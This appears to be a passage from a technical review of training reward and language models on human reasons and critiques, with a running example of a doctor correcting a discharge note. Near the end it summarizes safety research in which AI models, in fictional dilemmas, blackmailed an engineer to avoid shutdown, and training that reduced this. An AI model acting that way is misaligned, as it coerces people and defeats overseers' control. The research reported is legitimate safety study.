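A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1), and suppose the first number in each behavior's vector reflects size and the second color. At the start, the network maps the large red box to (0.5, 2.5) and the small blue box to (0, 0), so color contributes 2.5 of the gap of 3 between them. The table compares this with two states that training could reach.

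| State | D∥ (size) | D⊥ (color) | Chance of choosing the large box, training pair | Same, colors swapped | Reason loss | Equality restraint | Inequality restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2.5 | 95% | 12% | 0.47 | 6.25 | 2.18 |
| Color reduced | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Color removed | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Plain Bradley-Terry training can't distinguish the first row from the last, because the total gap is 3 in both. Every ReCouPLe term in the table favors the last row. The two restraints differ on the middle row. The equality version still penalizes it, while the inequality version barely does.

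The example assumes that redness lies at right angles to the reason. But the trainable network determines where redness goes, and if every larger cube is red, it could put redness along the reason and still satisfy the reason loss and the restraint. Adding a second task in which the larger cube is blue makes this harder. If the network adds s along the reason for a larger cube and k for a red one, the gaps along the reason are s + k in the first task and s − k in the second, and both can equal 3 only if k is zero. A network that treated color differently in each task could still put color along the reason, but it would have to learn a more complicated rule. Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe on at least two tasks with opposite colors in every color test, so their results don't show that a reason is enough when the coincidence holds in every task.

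### Swapped colors and a new task

In the main color test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. The test swapped the colors. Programs generated 1,000 comparisons per task, each with the reason "the cube is larger".

Two of the three baselines were trained without reasons, one on a single task and the other on several tasks together. The third adapted a method from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). It required the preferred behavior to score higher on what the reason described but didn't constrain the rest. The table gives the percentage of color-swapped comparisons that each reward model ranked correctly, averaged over three training runs.

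| Training method | Two tasks: pick | Two tasks: place | Four tasks: pick | Four tasks: push | Four tasks: place | Four tasks: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task, no reasons | 54 | 83 | 54 | 99 | 83 | 87 |
| Several tasks, no reasons | 60 | 82 | 71 | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Several tasks, reasons without restraint | 62 | 80 | 70 | 98 | 81 | 91 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82 | 94 | 77 | 100 | 88 | 86 |
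| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63 | 81 | 60 | 100 | 81 | 87 |

The paper's claimed improvement of "up to 1.5x" matches 82% against 54% in the first column, but the 54% is for a single-task baseline that was trained on only half as much data. Against the baseline trained on the same two tasks, the ratio is about 1.4. With four tasks, the equality version averages 88% and the baseline without reasons 86%, so most of the advantage disappears. Tasks with conflicting colors already weaken the coincidence, so adding the reason helps less.

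The reasons helped much more when the network was given camera images instead of a list of sizes, colors and positions. With four tasks, average accuracy on swapped colors was about 70% without reasons, 89% with reasons but no restraint, and over 98% with either version of ReCouPLe. A model trained only on picking got 17% right, far below chance, so it had evidently learned to judge by color.

Reasons also reduced the data needed. In the two-task setting without images, the equality version reached 73% on picking with 200 comparisons per task, while the baseline without reasons reached 69% with 2,000. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the equality version still reached 78%. Removing the restraint lowered its average over the two tasks from 87% to 73%, close to the baseline's 71%, so the restraint matters at least as much as the reasons.

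The "2x" claim is about a task that was not used in training. Hwang and colleagues trained on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They tested on picking up and placing the puck with no wall. The reward in this benchmark sums several parts, such as grip and progress toward the goal, and a program selected one part as the reason for each preference. The table again shows the percentage of comparisons ranked correctly.

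| Training method | Push | Push, wall | Pick and place, wall | Pick and place (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 87 | 89 | 58 | 55 |
| Reasons without restraint | 87 | 90 | 65 | 55 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 86 | 84 | 65 | 66 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 89 | 82 | 66 | 63 |

The doubling refers to how often a robot completed the new task after training on the learned rewards, averaged over three runs. Accuracy on the new task rose only by a factor of 1.2, on a test set of 100 comparisons. A modest gain in accuracy can make a large difference to a robot that optimizes the reward, but three runs on one new task are weak evidence of a doubling.

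### Asking which features mattered

Peng and colleagues ask people which features decided their choice and treat the rest as irrelevant. They then swap the irrelevant features between the two options, keep the person's choice the same, and add the result to the training data. If two mushrooms differ in six features and a person names only one, swapping the other five gives 2⁵ = 32 pairs, including the original. ReCouPLe's inequality version does something similar with its imaginary pair but doesn't need a list of features.

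In simulations and in a study with 36 participants, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than verdicts alone, especially when few features mattered. But the participants followed preferences that the researchers had assigned, so they knew which features counted. Participants who compared the options feature by feature took longer than those who gave only verdicts. Oddly, those who compared features and also described the important ones did not take longer. Each group had only 12 people, so this is weak evidence that giving reasons takes no extra effort.

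A system can also propose the reasons and let people correct them. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs and condenses them into a short list of named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions include privacy and social harmony. The language model then judges which options rank higher on each dimension, and a program finds the direction in a text encoder's space that best matches those judgments. This reduces each choice from 4,096 numbers to ten.

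After each choice, the screen shows three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version, the participant affirms or removes each inference. In the other, the participant can move it to any of five levels, from "downplay" to "prioritize". The answers are averaged into a vector θ̄, and the program finds the preferences θ that minimize:

Bradley-Terry loss on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

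The first penalty keeps all the preferences small, and the second pulls them toward the participant's answers with strength μ.

The researchers tested this on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between movies, with 20 choices each. A third of the participants made choices without seeing any inferences, and their baseline used ten random directions in place of the named dimensions. The baseline for the other two groups used the named dimensions but ignored the feedback. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on held-out choices. "Tuned" settings were selected after the experiment using other participants' data, and "live" settings ran during it.

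| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Movies, tuned | Movies, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding affirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding five-level edits | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

Most of the gain came from the named dimensions, before anyone made corrections. Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Compared with ten directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible, the named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on movies. Feedback helped most after only a few choices, when the choices carried little information. With the live settings, only affirm-or-remove feedback on dilemmas had a statistically significant effect.

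On movies, affirm-or-remove feedback didn't improve prediction, yet participants clearly preferred the summaries of their preferences that used it. Someone's approval of a stated reason is therefore weak evidence that the reason will predict their choices, especially since the screen suggests an answer each time and accepting it takes the least effort.

### Changing the scene instead of the motion

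People can also show the reason without words. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a nearby cup, take a longer path and change its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes replaying the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, the reason for the correction must involve the objects the person moved. The paper's method, FERRET, learns from both corrected motions and moved objects. It treats each correction as a sequence from bad to acceptable and trains the predicted cost to fall along that sequence.

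The baseline was FERL, an earlier method that learns from corrections to the robot's motion. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and trained each model five times. In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the researchers corrected the robot by moving it, every model learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When they moved the laptop instead, a model that represents each object's position relative to the arm learned roughly the right area. Two graph networks, which also represent relations between objects, learned too wide an area, and FERL couldn't learn that the laptop was the object to avoid.

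In a harder test, the laptop was a problem only when the robot carried an open cup. The researchers added sequences with a closed cup and trained the models to treat every moment in them as equally good. The graph networks then made almost no errors with the closed cup. These sequences serve the same purpose as the exception in the discharge note, where the doctor says when the usual rule doesn't apply.

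Something similar could work for text. The doctor could leave the draft's 750 mg in place and edit the chart until the draft is correct. If changing the dose in the chart to 750 is enough, the rule is to match the chart, not that lower doses are safer. As with the laptop, this works only if the doctor changes one thing at a time.

### When the reason is incomplete or wrong

If the doctor explains the dose but doesn't mention "probable pneumonia", ReCouPLe's equality version trains the reward model to score the two notes equally apart from the dose, as if "probable" made no difference. The inequality version lets the wording affect the scores, as long as it affects them less than the dose does.

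The program that drew reasons for the new-task test was designed to give incomplete ones. If one part of the reward favors the winner by 2 points, another by 1 and a third by 0, the program names them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, respectively. Hwang and colleagues used the same procedure in a test with a misleading background color. On the two tasks, the inequality version ranked 79% and 90% of the swapped comparisons correctly, compared with 71% and 76% for the equality version and 37% and 23% without reasons. The inequality version, which is the looser restraint, seems the better choice when reasons vary and each is incomplete.

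A system can also look for what is missing from its demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) assume that people's demonstrations tend to vary little in the features they care about. Their robot names the features that vary widely and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the intended reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. *Masked IRL* (2025) instead uses demonstrations to clarify an ambiguous instruction.

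A wrong reason is more dangerous. If the user in the box example says "because it's red", ReCouPLe drives the weight on size toward zero and the weight on color toward 3. The model's chance of choosing a large blue box over a small red one then falls to 5%, compared with 50% for a model that splits the weight evenly. Hwang and colleagues assumed that reasons are reliable and didn't test wrong ones. Even sincere experts can give wrong reasons, because the criteria they state don't always match their scores.

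The best evidence on wrong reasons comes from text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had language models write a reason for each preference pair. Their loss adds a term to DPO that trains the model to write the reason when it sees the pair and the verdict:

DPO loss − γ · log π(reason | prompt, both answers, verdict)

A model trained with correct reasons won over 60% of comparisons against one trained by DPO alone, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to the wrong pair, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of comparisons against the model trained with correct reasons. A model trained with reasons that stated the opposite of the truth won 10% and lost 87%. Neither test compared bad reasons directly with no reasons, but the margins are so large that bad reasons are probably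 much worse than none.

### From robots to text

Reasons can change what a text model learns. On one dataset that Just and colleagues used, the model trained with reasons wrote answers less than a fifth as long as those of the model trained with DPO alone. The preferred answers in that dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones, and the general reasons often mentioned qualities such as conciseness. Models also learned faster from general reasons than from detailed ones, perhaps because general reasons apply to more pairs.

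But this loss, unlike ReCouPLe's, doesn't make the preference depend on the reason. A model could learn to write "the dose matches the chart" while still favoring prose. *R-Align* (2026) describes a related failure, which it calls spurious correctness. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing can choose the right answer but justify it with unsound reasoning.

ReCouPLe may be hard to apply to text. A cube's size is visible in the scene, but whether a dose is right depends on the relation between the note and the chart. The network has to represent that relation before anyone can use a reason to isolate it, and FERL failed with the laptop because its input lacked the necessary information. Text also varies in more ways than a short list can capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 15 named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation among language model responses, while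 ten covered about 15% for dilemmas and movies. They didn't test the response dimensions with participants.

A more direct way to teach a model to ignore an irrelevant feature is to train it on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in that feature. Training labels each answer the winner half the time, which pushes the gap between their scores toward zero. Moya and colleagues tested ties on a small language model trained to prefer safe answers. The safe answers usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer stripped of emojis. The model got 59% of the test right with 500 randomly chosen ties, and 68% with 500 chosen because its scores for the two answers differed most.

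An expert's reason could help a hospital decide which pairs of notes to label as ties. If the doctor says that the dose mattered and the layout didn't, the corrected note in prose and the same note in bullets form a tie. A program can make that pair because it can change the layout without changing the facts. It can't make a tie by removing the word "probable", because that changes the diagnosis.

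## Turning written critiques into changes in the model

The reasons in ReCouPLe pass through a reward model, but a critique can also train the writing model directly. Suppose the doctor leaves the draft discharge note as it is and writes a comment: "The dose doesn't match the medication chart." A capable model can usually fix the note with this comment. But the improvement lasts only while the comment is in the model's input, and the next patient's note may contain the same mistake. To make the improvement last, developers have to train the model to write the better note without the comment.

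### Training on revised answers

In the oldest of these methods, imitation learning from language feedback, a model writes a draft and a person critiques it. A model then uses the critique to write several revisions, and a model picks the one that best follows the critique. Finally, developers fine-tune a model to write that revision from the original request alone.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. In a smaller 2022 version, the researchers had written the critiques themselves. This time they hired annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of a model's summary for each of 5,000 posts. The annotators also wrote their own summary of each post, which provided a natural comparison.

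Human evaluators then compared summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries that people had written. GPT-3 won 31.3% of these comparisons after fine-tuning on the revisions, 28.9% after fine-tuning on the annotators' own summaries, and 27.3% after fine-tuning on the uncorrected drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.4-point advantage of training on revisions rather than the annotators' summaries could easily be due to chance. A combined system generated 64 summaries with the model trained on revisions and chose among them with a reward model trained on A-or-B comparisons. It won 50.8% of the time, though in a separate evaluation.

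The critiques accounted for only part of the improvement from draft to revision. Evaluators preferred the revision to the draft 59% of the time when the model revised without a critique, 64% when it had one, and 69% when a model also picked the best of five revisions. Even the picked revisions, which were used as training texts, fixed the annotator's main complaint only 57% of the time.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains on revised answers, but with reinforcement learning. Its baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of the studies below also use for comparison. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores each one. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Every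 token in an answer gets the same training signal, and if all the answers fail, there is no signal.

Song and colleagues score each revision against the average of the first attempts. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts are right and every revision is right. The difference is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training makes the revised answers more likely as responses to the original question. If the revisions were compared with each other instead, the difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

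The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. One task was Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a critique in its input, the trained model solved 80% of these puzzles, compared with 37% after GRPO. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the gain was only from 53% to 55%. With ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, the model solved 35% of the puzzles on its first attempt, because it mostly learned to use critiques rather than to do without them. Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct also gave worse results.

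A second method in the same study trains the model to predict the critique from the question and the answer, much as Just and colleagues train a model to write the reason for a preference. The method reached 88% on the puzzles and 57% on MATH500. It doesn't use the revised answer as a target, so learning to recognize mistakes apparently helps a model avoid them.

### Keeping the critique as an input

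Once a revision exists, imitation learning no longer uses the critique. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep it in the training example. They put the critique before the question and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it:

maximize the average of log π(answer | critique, question)

Bad answers stay in the training data alongside the criticism they received. When the model is in use, the developer puts praise such as "correct and clear" before the question, and the model writes the kind of answer that received such praise in training.

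Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose that, for a given chart, the model writes the right dose in 20% of its drafts. A reviewer comments "dose correct" on 90% of those drafts and, by mistake, on 5% of the others. The share of drafts with this comment that have the right dose is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

A model that fits these examples perfectly would therefore write the right dose 82% of the time when the comment is in its input. A second stage improves on this. The model writes new answers with praise in its input, a reviewer criticizes them, and training continues on the new pairs.

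The reviewer in the experiments was another model, GPT-5-nano. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, which used numerical scores from the same reviewer, performed about the same, at 38.4%. The result also depended on the training schedule, since taking one training step per batch of answers instead of four gave only 35.3%.

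The model learned to respond to the critique in its input, solving 68.5% of MATH500 when the input contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. But it had solved 63.8% before training, so it learned to write bad answers on request far more thoroughly than it learned to write good ones. Short answers also received praise for being concise, and training on that praise made answers even shorter. Training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

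This method makes poor use of specific corrections. If the doctor writes "The dose should be 500 mg", training pairs the comment with the note that lists 750 mg. The model learns what kind of note receives such a comment, but this example doesn't train it to write 500 mg.

### Re-scoring the original answer

Self-distillation, which trains a model to do without feedback what it does with it, can use the doctor's comment at the exact place where the draft went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a version that works as follows:

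1. The model answers a question.
2. Feedback on the answer arrives.
3. The same model takes the question and the feedback as input and goes through its original answer token by token. It doesn't write a new answer. At each position, it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the feedback and the part of the answer before that position.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback toward these new predictions.

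The model with feedback in its input is called the self-teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Write x for the question, f for the feedback, and y₍<t₎ for the part of the answer before position t. The objective is:

minimize Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i))

The dot stands for all possible next tokens. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and equals zero when they match. Training holds the self-teacher's predictions fixed at each step, because otherwise the model could reduce the difference by learning to ignore the feedback.

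Take the point in the discharge note where the model wrote "750", and suppose that only two tokens are plausible there.

| Next token | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.7 | 0.1 | log(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ −1.95 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 0.9 | log(0.9 / 0.3) ≈ 1.10 |

The loss at this position is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ 1.03. Training reduces it by making "750" less likely and "500" more likely, even though "500" never appeared in the draft. Where the comment doesn't change the predictions, the log ratios and the loss are zero. GRPO would instead penalize every token of a failed note equally, including the correct ones.

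In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B wrote code to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's predictions differed from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. The main experiments used feedback that was less like a person's comment: error messages and failed tests from running the code, plus a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt.

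The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 28% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. The researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same problems, checking answers against half of each problem's tests during training and all of them during evaluation. The scores therefore seem to reflect practice on these problems rather than skill on new ones, but this applies to both methods.

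The same experiment included a method close to imitation learning from language feedback, in which the model learned to reproduce the self-teacher's successful answers. This method reached 42.7%. Re-scoring the student's own answers worked better than imitating improved ones, probably because it trains the model on the mistakes it makes.

The self-teacher has to be good at using feedback, and small models often aren't. Self-distillation did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scheurer and colleagues had found a similar limit when they asked models to remove particular words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest only 8.2%. The self-teacher also needs to be stable. The best accuracy on the programming problems was 36% when the self-teacher changed freely with the student, 49% when the researchers froze it, and 51% when they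 let it change slowly.

### Critiques that follow the solver's steps

The form of a critique matters as well as its accuracy, because the self-teacher is influenced by whatever text it receives. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared two kinds of text for the self-teacher on mathematics problems. One was a reference solution, a complete correct derivation from the dataset. The other was a critique that followed the solver's own steps. The model QwQ-32B, which also had the reference solution in its input, wrote the critique by copying the correct steps, replacing the first wrong step, and continuing from there in the solver's style.

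The solver was Qwen3-1.7B, and the researchers chose problems that it could sometimes solve but usually didn't. They trained on 282 problems and tested on 30, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training method | Correct attempts | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Self-distillation, step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

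Step-aligned critiques beat GRPO by 16.11 points and reference solutions by 5.27. With step-aligned critiques, 129 of 360 attempts were correct, compared with 71 for GRPO and 110 for reference solutions. These are small numbers, and the 12 attempts at each problem aren't independent of each other. The researchers also picked the best point in training separately for each method and measure, using the same 30 test problems, which inflates the scores. They report a gap of about 8 points between self-distillation and GRPO at the end of training. The result is promising, but 16.11 points is probably too high.

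Kara and Ersoy explain the advantage by looking at the log ratios token by token in individual solutions. A reference solution usually differs from the solver's work in notation and wording even where the solver was right, so the self-teacher lowers the probability of correct tokens because of their style. With a step-aligned critique, the correct steps became more likely and the probability dropped just after the mistake.

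Small changes to the critique disrupted this pattern. When the critic quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the self-teacher tended to copy the quotation, which made the mistake more likely. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step, correct tokens became less likely, much as they did with a reference solution. Hübotter and colleagues found a similar effect in code, where adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's input lowered accuracy after training from 48.3% to 44.5%.

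QwQ-32B wrote a correction, with a short verdict on each step. The doctor's signed note has much the same form, so a hospital could give it to the self-teacher, though turning the bullets into prose would disturb the alignment. None of these studies tried this with human edits.

### Being told what is wrong or shown what is right

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested more directly whether the self-teacher reacts to mistakes. They took wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Olmo-3-32B-Think on Knights and Knaves puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. A grader model marked the sentences where the reasoning went wrong, and a mark counted only if both judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, accepted it. To see how lenient the judges were, the researchers replaced a quarter of the marked sentences with control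 sentences.

Each model then re-scored its own wrong answers with either a reference solution or a critique in its input. The critique quoted each mistaken sentence and explained why it was wrong. Either GPT-5.2 or the model itself wrote the critique, using the same reference solution. The researchers subtracted the effect of a placebo, a reference solution or critique from a different problem, to remove changes that any text of that kind would cause.

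They compared the 20 tokens after the first mistake with similar stretches after correct sentences in the same answer. The table shows how far the two differ, in standard deviations, for the easier mathematics problems. A useful signal has a positive "shift", meaning the predictions change more after the mistake than after correct sentences, and a negative "correction", meaning the model's original words become less likely after the mistake.

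| Text in the self-teacher's input | Qwen 1.7B: shift | Correction | Olmo 7B: shift | Correction | Olmo 32B: shift | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.99 | −0.90 | +0.89 | −0.59 | +0.96 | −0.50 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.25 | −0.14 | +0.41 | −0.18 | +0.54 | −0.39 |

The reference solution contains everything needed to find the mistake, but the self-teacher would have to compare two derivations to do so. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that re-scoring gives it no chance to make this comparison, whereas writing a critique does. The other two tasks gave broadly similar results. One exception was the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on the logic puzzles, where the reference solution produced almost as much correction (−0.41) as the GPT-5.2 critique (−0.43).

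The reason in a critique contributed more to the correction than the quotation did. On the logic puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B, the correction was −0.62 with the full critique, −0.47 with only the reason and −0.16 with only the quotation. When the larger Qwen3-8B did the re-scoring, a quotation alone gave +0.21, so the mistaken words became more likely, which fits Kara and Ersoy's finding about copying. The reason alone kept about two-thirds to three-quarters of the shift, so it is a little too neat to conclude, as the paper does, that the quotation determines where the self-teacher reacts and the reason determines how. If a doctor has time for only one of the two, the reason is the better choice.

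The difference between critiques and reference solutions mostly disappeared in training. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles with four to eight islanders and tested it on 300 puzzles with nine to eleven. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Adding critiques by GPT-5-mini raised this by 5.5 points, and adding self-distillation from reference solutions raised it by 5.8. Using both gave 60.6%, or 59.3% when the model wrote its own critiques, so the model seems to learn partly different things from the two kinds of text. The similar gains from each suggest that Kara and Ersoy's 5.27-point advantage for critiques may not hold in general. Reference solutions are evidently useful for training even though their signal at the first mistake is weak.

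### Rubrics as the teacher's private information

An open-ended question may have many good answers and no single reference solution. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the self-teacher a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one question. Each criterion has a label such as "essential" or "pitfall". The student never receives the rubric. A rubric is narrower than the general principles that some developers train on, but unlike a critique, it doesn't depend on what the student wrote.

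The researchers first trained a model to write a rubric from the question alone. They then used its rubrics to train Qwen3-8B on science questions. To test whether the content of the rubrics mattered, they also trained with damaged versions. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 69.2 |
| GRPO, with scores based on rubrics | 69.6 |
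| Self-distillation, reference answer | 69.7 |
| Self-distillation, rubric | 70.6 |
| Self-distillation, half the criteria removed | 70.2 |
| Self-distillation, same general rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| Self-distillation, rubric from a different question | 70.0 |

A rubric from the wrong question still produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points gained. Having the right criteria therefore added at most about 0.6 points, which could be noise. Perhaps any list of criteria makes the self-teacher answer more carefully, and the student learns this general habit.

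Some of the gain in Kara and Ersoy's critique experiments could have the same source as this result, since they didn't also train with critiques of other problems for comparison. Maniparambil and colleagues used placebos when they measured the signal but don't report a training run with mismatched critiques. Song and colleagues' comparison with bare verdicts is better evidence that content matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of a relevant critique from that of an irrelevant one of the same length.

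### Critiques from doctors

Almost all of the feedback in these experiments came from models or programs.

| Study | Source of the feedback | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Paid human annotators | Summaries of Reddit posts |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Mathematics, general reasoning |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Code tests and the model's own correct solutions | Programming |
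| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Puzzles, mathematics, creative writing |
| Kara and Ersoy | QwQ-32B | Mathematics |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini or the model itself | Logic puzzles, mathematics |
| Gu and colleagues | A model trained to write rubrics | Science questions |

None of the seven studies measures how well a model learns from an expert's critiques. The only one with human critiques used experienced annotators with no special knowledge of the subject, and summarizing a Reddit post doesn't require any. Maniparambil and colleagues repeated their signal test on solutions where people had marked the wrong step, with similar results, but a model still wrote the critiques. Kara and Ersoy cite other work from 2026 in which the self-teacher receives feedback from users, which is closer to the doctor's situation.

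Who writes the critiques may matter. The 2022 version of imitation learning beat an existing instruction-tuned model using 100 critiques by the researchers themselves, but the 2023 version lost to the same model using 100 critiques by annotators. Scheurer and colleagues think one likely reason is that their own critiques more often described what the summary should contain. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate both a careful reviewer and a casual user. Training on the casual comments gave 32.8% on mathematics, compared with 35.3% for the careful ones. A busy doctor's comments may resemble the casual ones in form, even if the doctor knows far more than the simulated reviewer or user.

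A comment about the inhaler, which the chart doesn't mention, could cause more trouble in self-distillation than in imitation learning. If the doctor comments, "Mention that she stopped using her inhaler," the self-teacher will make such a sentence more likely, and training will move the student the same way. In imitation learning, other patients' notes would at least hold the sentence to its true rate. Notes without comments don't do this in self-distillation, because they give the self-teacher nothing to react to. The sentence could become steadily more common until it appeared in notes where it was false and doctors objected. A hospital could reduce this risk by screening comments before training, as *Actionable Feedback* does with ungrounded edits.

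## Which explanations help, and which mislead

A doctor correcting a model's draft might write "The dose doesn't match the medication chart", which shows where the draft went wrong and hints at why, but doesn't give the right dose. Another doctor might write only "500 mg", which gives the right dose without a reason. Most studies of training on critiques treat both comments as the same kind of feedback, so their results don't show which part of a comment was useful.

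### The parts of an explanation

Borges and colleagues propose a scheme called FELT for separating these parts. The letters stand for feedback, errors, learner and task, which together should determine whether a comment helps. The feedback itself can have four types of content:

- Learner status: what the answer got right or wrong.
- Goal: the correct answer, or an example of one.
- Procedural: instructions for the next attempt.
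- Peripheral: background, such as a clarification of the task.

Ten further dimensions describe the form of a comment, such as how detailed it is, how much of the answer it covers, whether it praises or criticizes, and how much of it is new to the learner. FELT comes from research on human students, and Borges and colleagues haven't tested whether the ten dimensions matter for models. Even students don't always benefit from feedback, since a 1996 review found that it made performance worse in 38% of cases.

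FELT is too general to serve as a form for a busy doctor. Text correction offers a more practical format. In *CSRP*, Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small model to correct Chinese sentences by locating the error, classifying it, explaining it, and only then writing the corrected sentence. In one example, the sentence "I ate an apple today" has the wrong first character in "apple". According to the explanation, this is a spelling error that confuses two characters that look alike, and the word as written doesn't exist in modern Chinese.

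With one more field, for evidence, the same format fits the dose in the discharge note.

| Field | Entry | Type of content in FELT |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Antibiotic line, "750 mg a day" | Learner status |
| Type | Factual error in medical content | Learner status |
| Reason | The discharge dose has to match the medication chart | Peripheral |
| Evidence | The medication chart lists 500 mg a day | Peripheral |
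| Repair | Replace 750 with 500 | Goal |

The reason counts as peripheral because it clarifies the task. "Copy the dose from the medication chart" would be procedural. The evidence field is probably worth the few seconds it takes to fill in. For the inhaler, the doctor would have to enter "the patient told me", which would mark the edit as ungrounded without relying on a model's prediction.

Explanations in this format improved the Chinese corrector. Its grammar score rose from 42.6 to 45.5 and its spelling score from 52.0 to 56.3. Both scores combine the share of its edits that are right with the share of errors it fixes. Another model, Qwen-Plus, wrote the training explanations after being shown the correct sentences. Three annotators checked 1,000 of these explanations and judged 95.2% faithful by majority vote. But the trained model also writes an explanation before each new correction,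 so some of the gain may come from working through the problem in writing before it answers.

Some explanations give away the answer. In *XATU*, Zhang, Iso and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 text edits with an explanation for each. On one task, removing biased wording from Wikipedia sentences, a fine-tuned LLaMA model scored 63 with a general instruction and 91 with the explanation. However, GPT-4 had written the explanations after seeing the finished edits, and LLaMA received them during the test. A description of what changed nearly gives the correct answer, so the result doesn't show that a reason for one edit helps with the next.

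### Right actions with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on generalization. In earlier research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, looked for training that would prevent this in situations the training data didn't cover.

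The researchers began with about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the test scenarios, and kept only transcripts in which the model didn't take the harmful option. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the training resembled the test.

For other versions of the dataset, the researchers added an instruction while generating the responses and removed it before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The model still avoided the harmful option, but more often discussed why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The reasons were in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's hidden reasoning.

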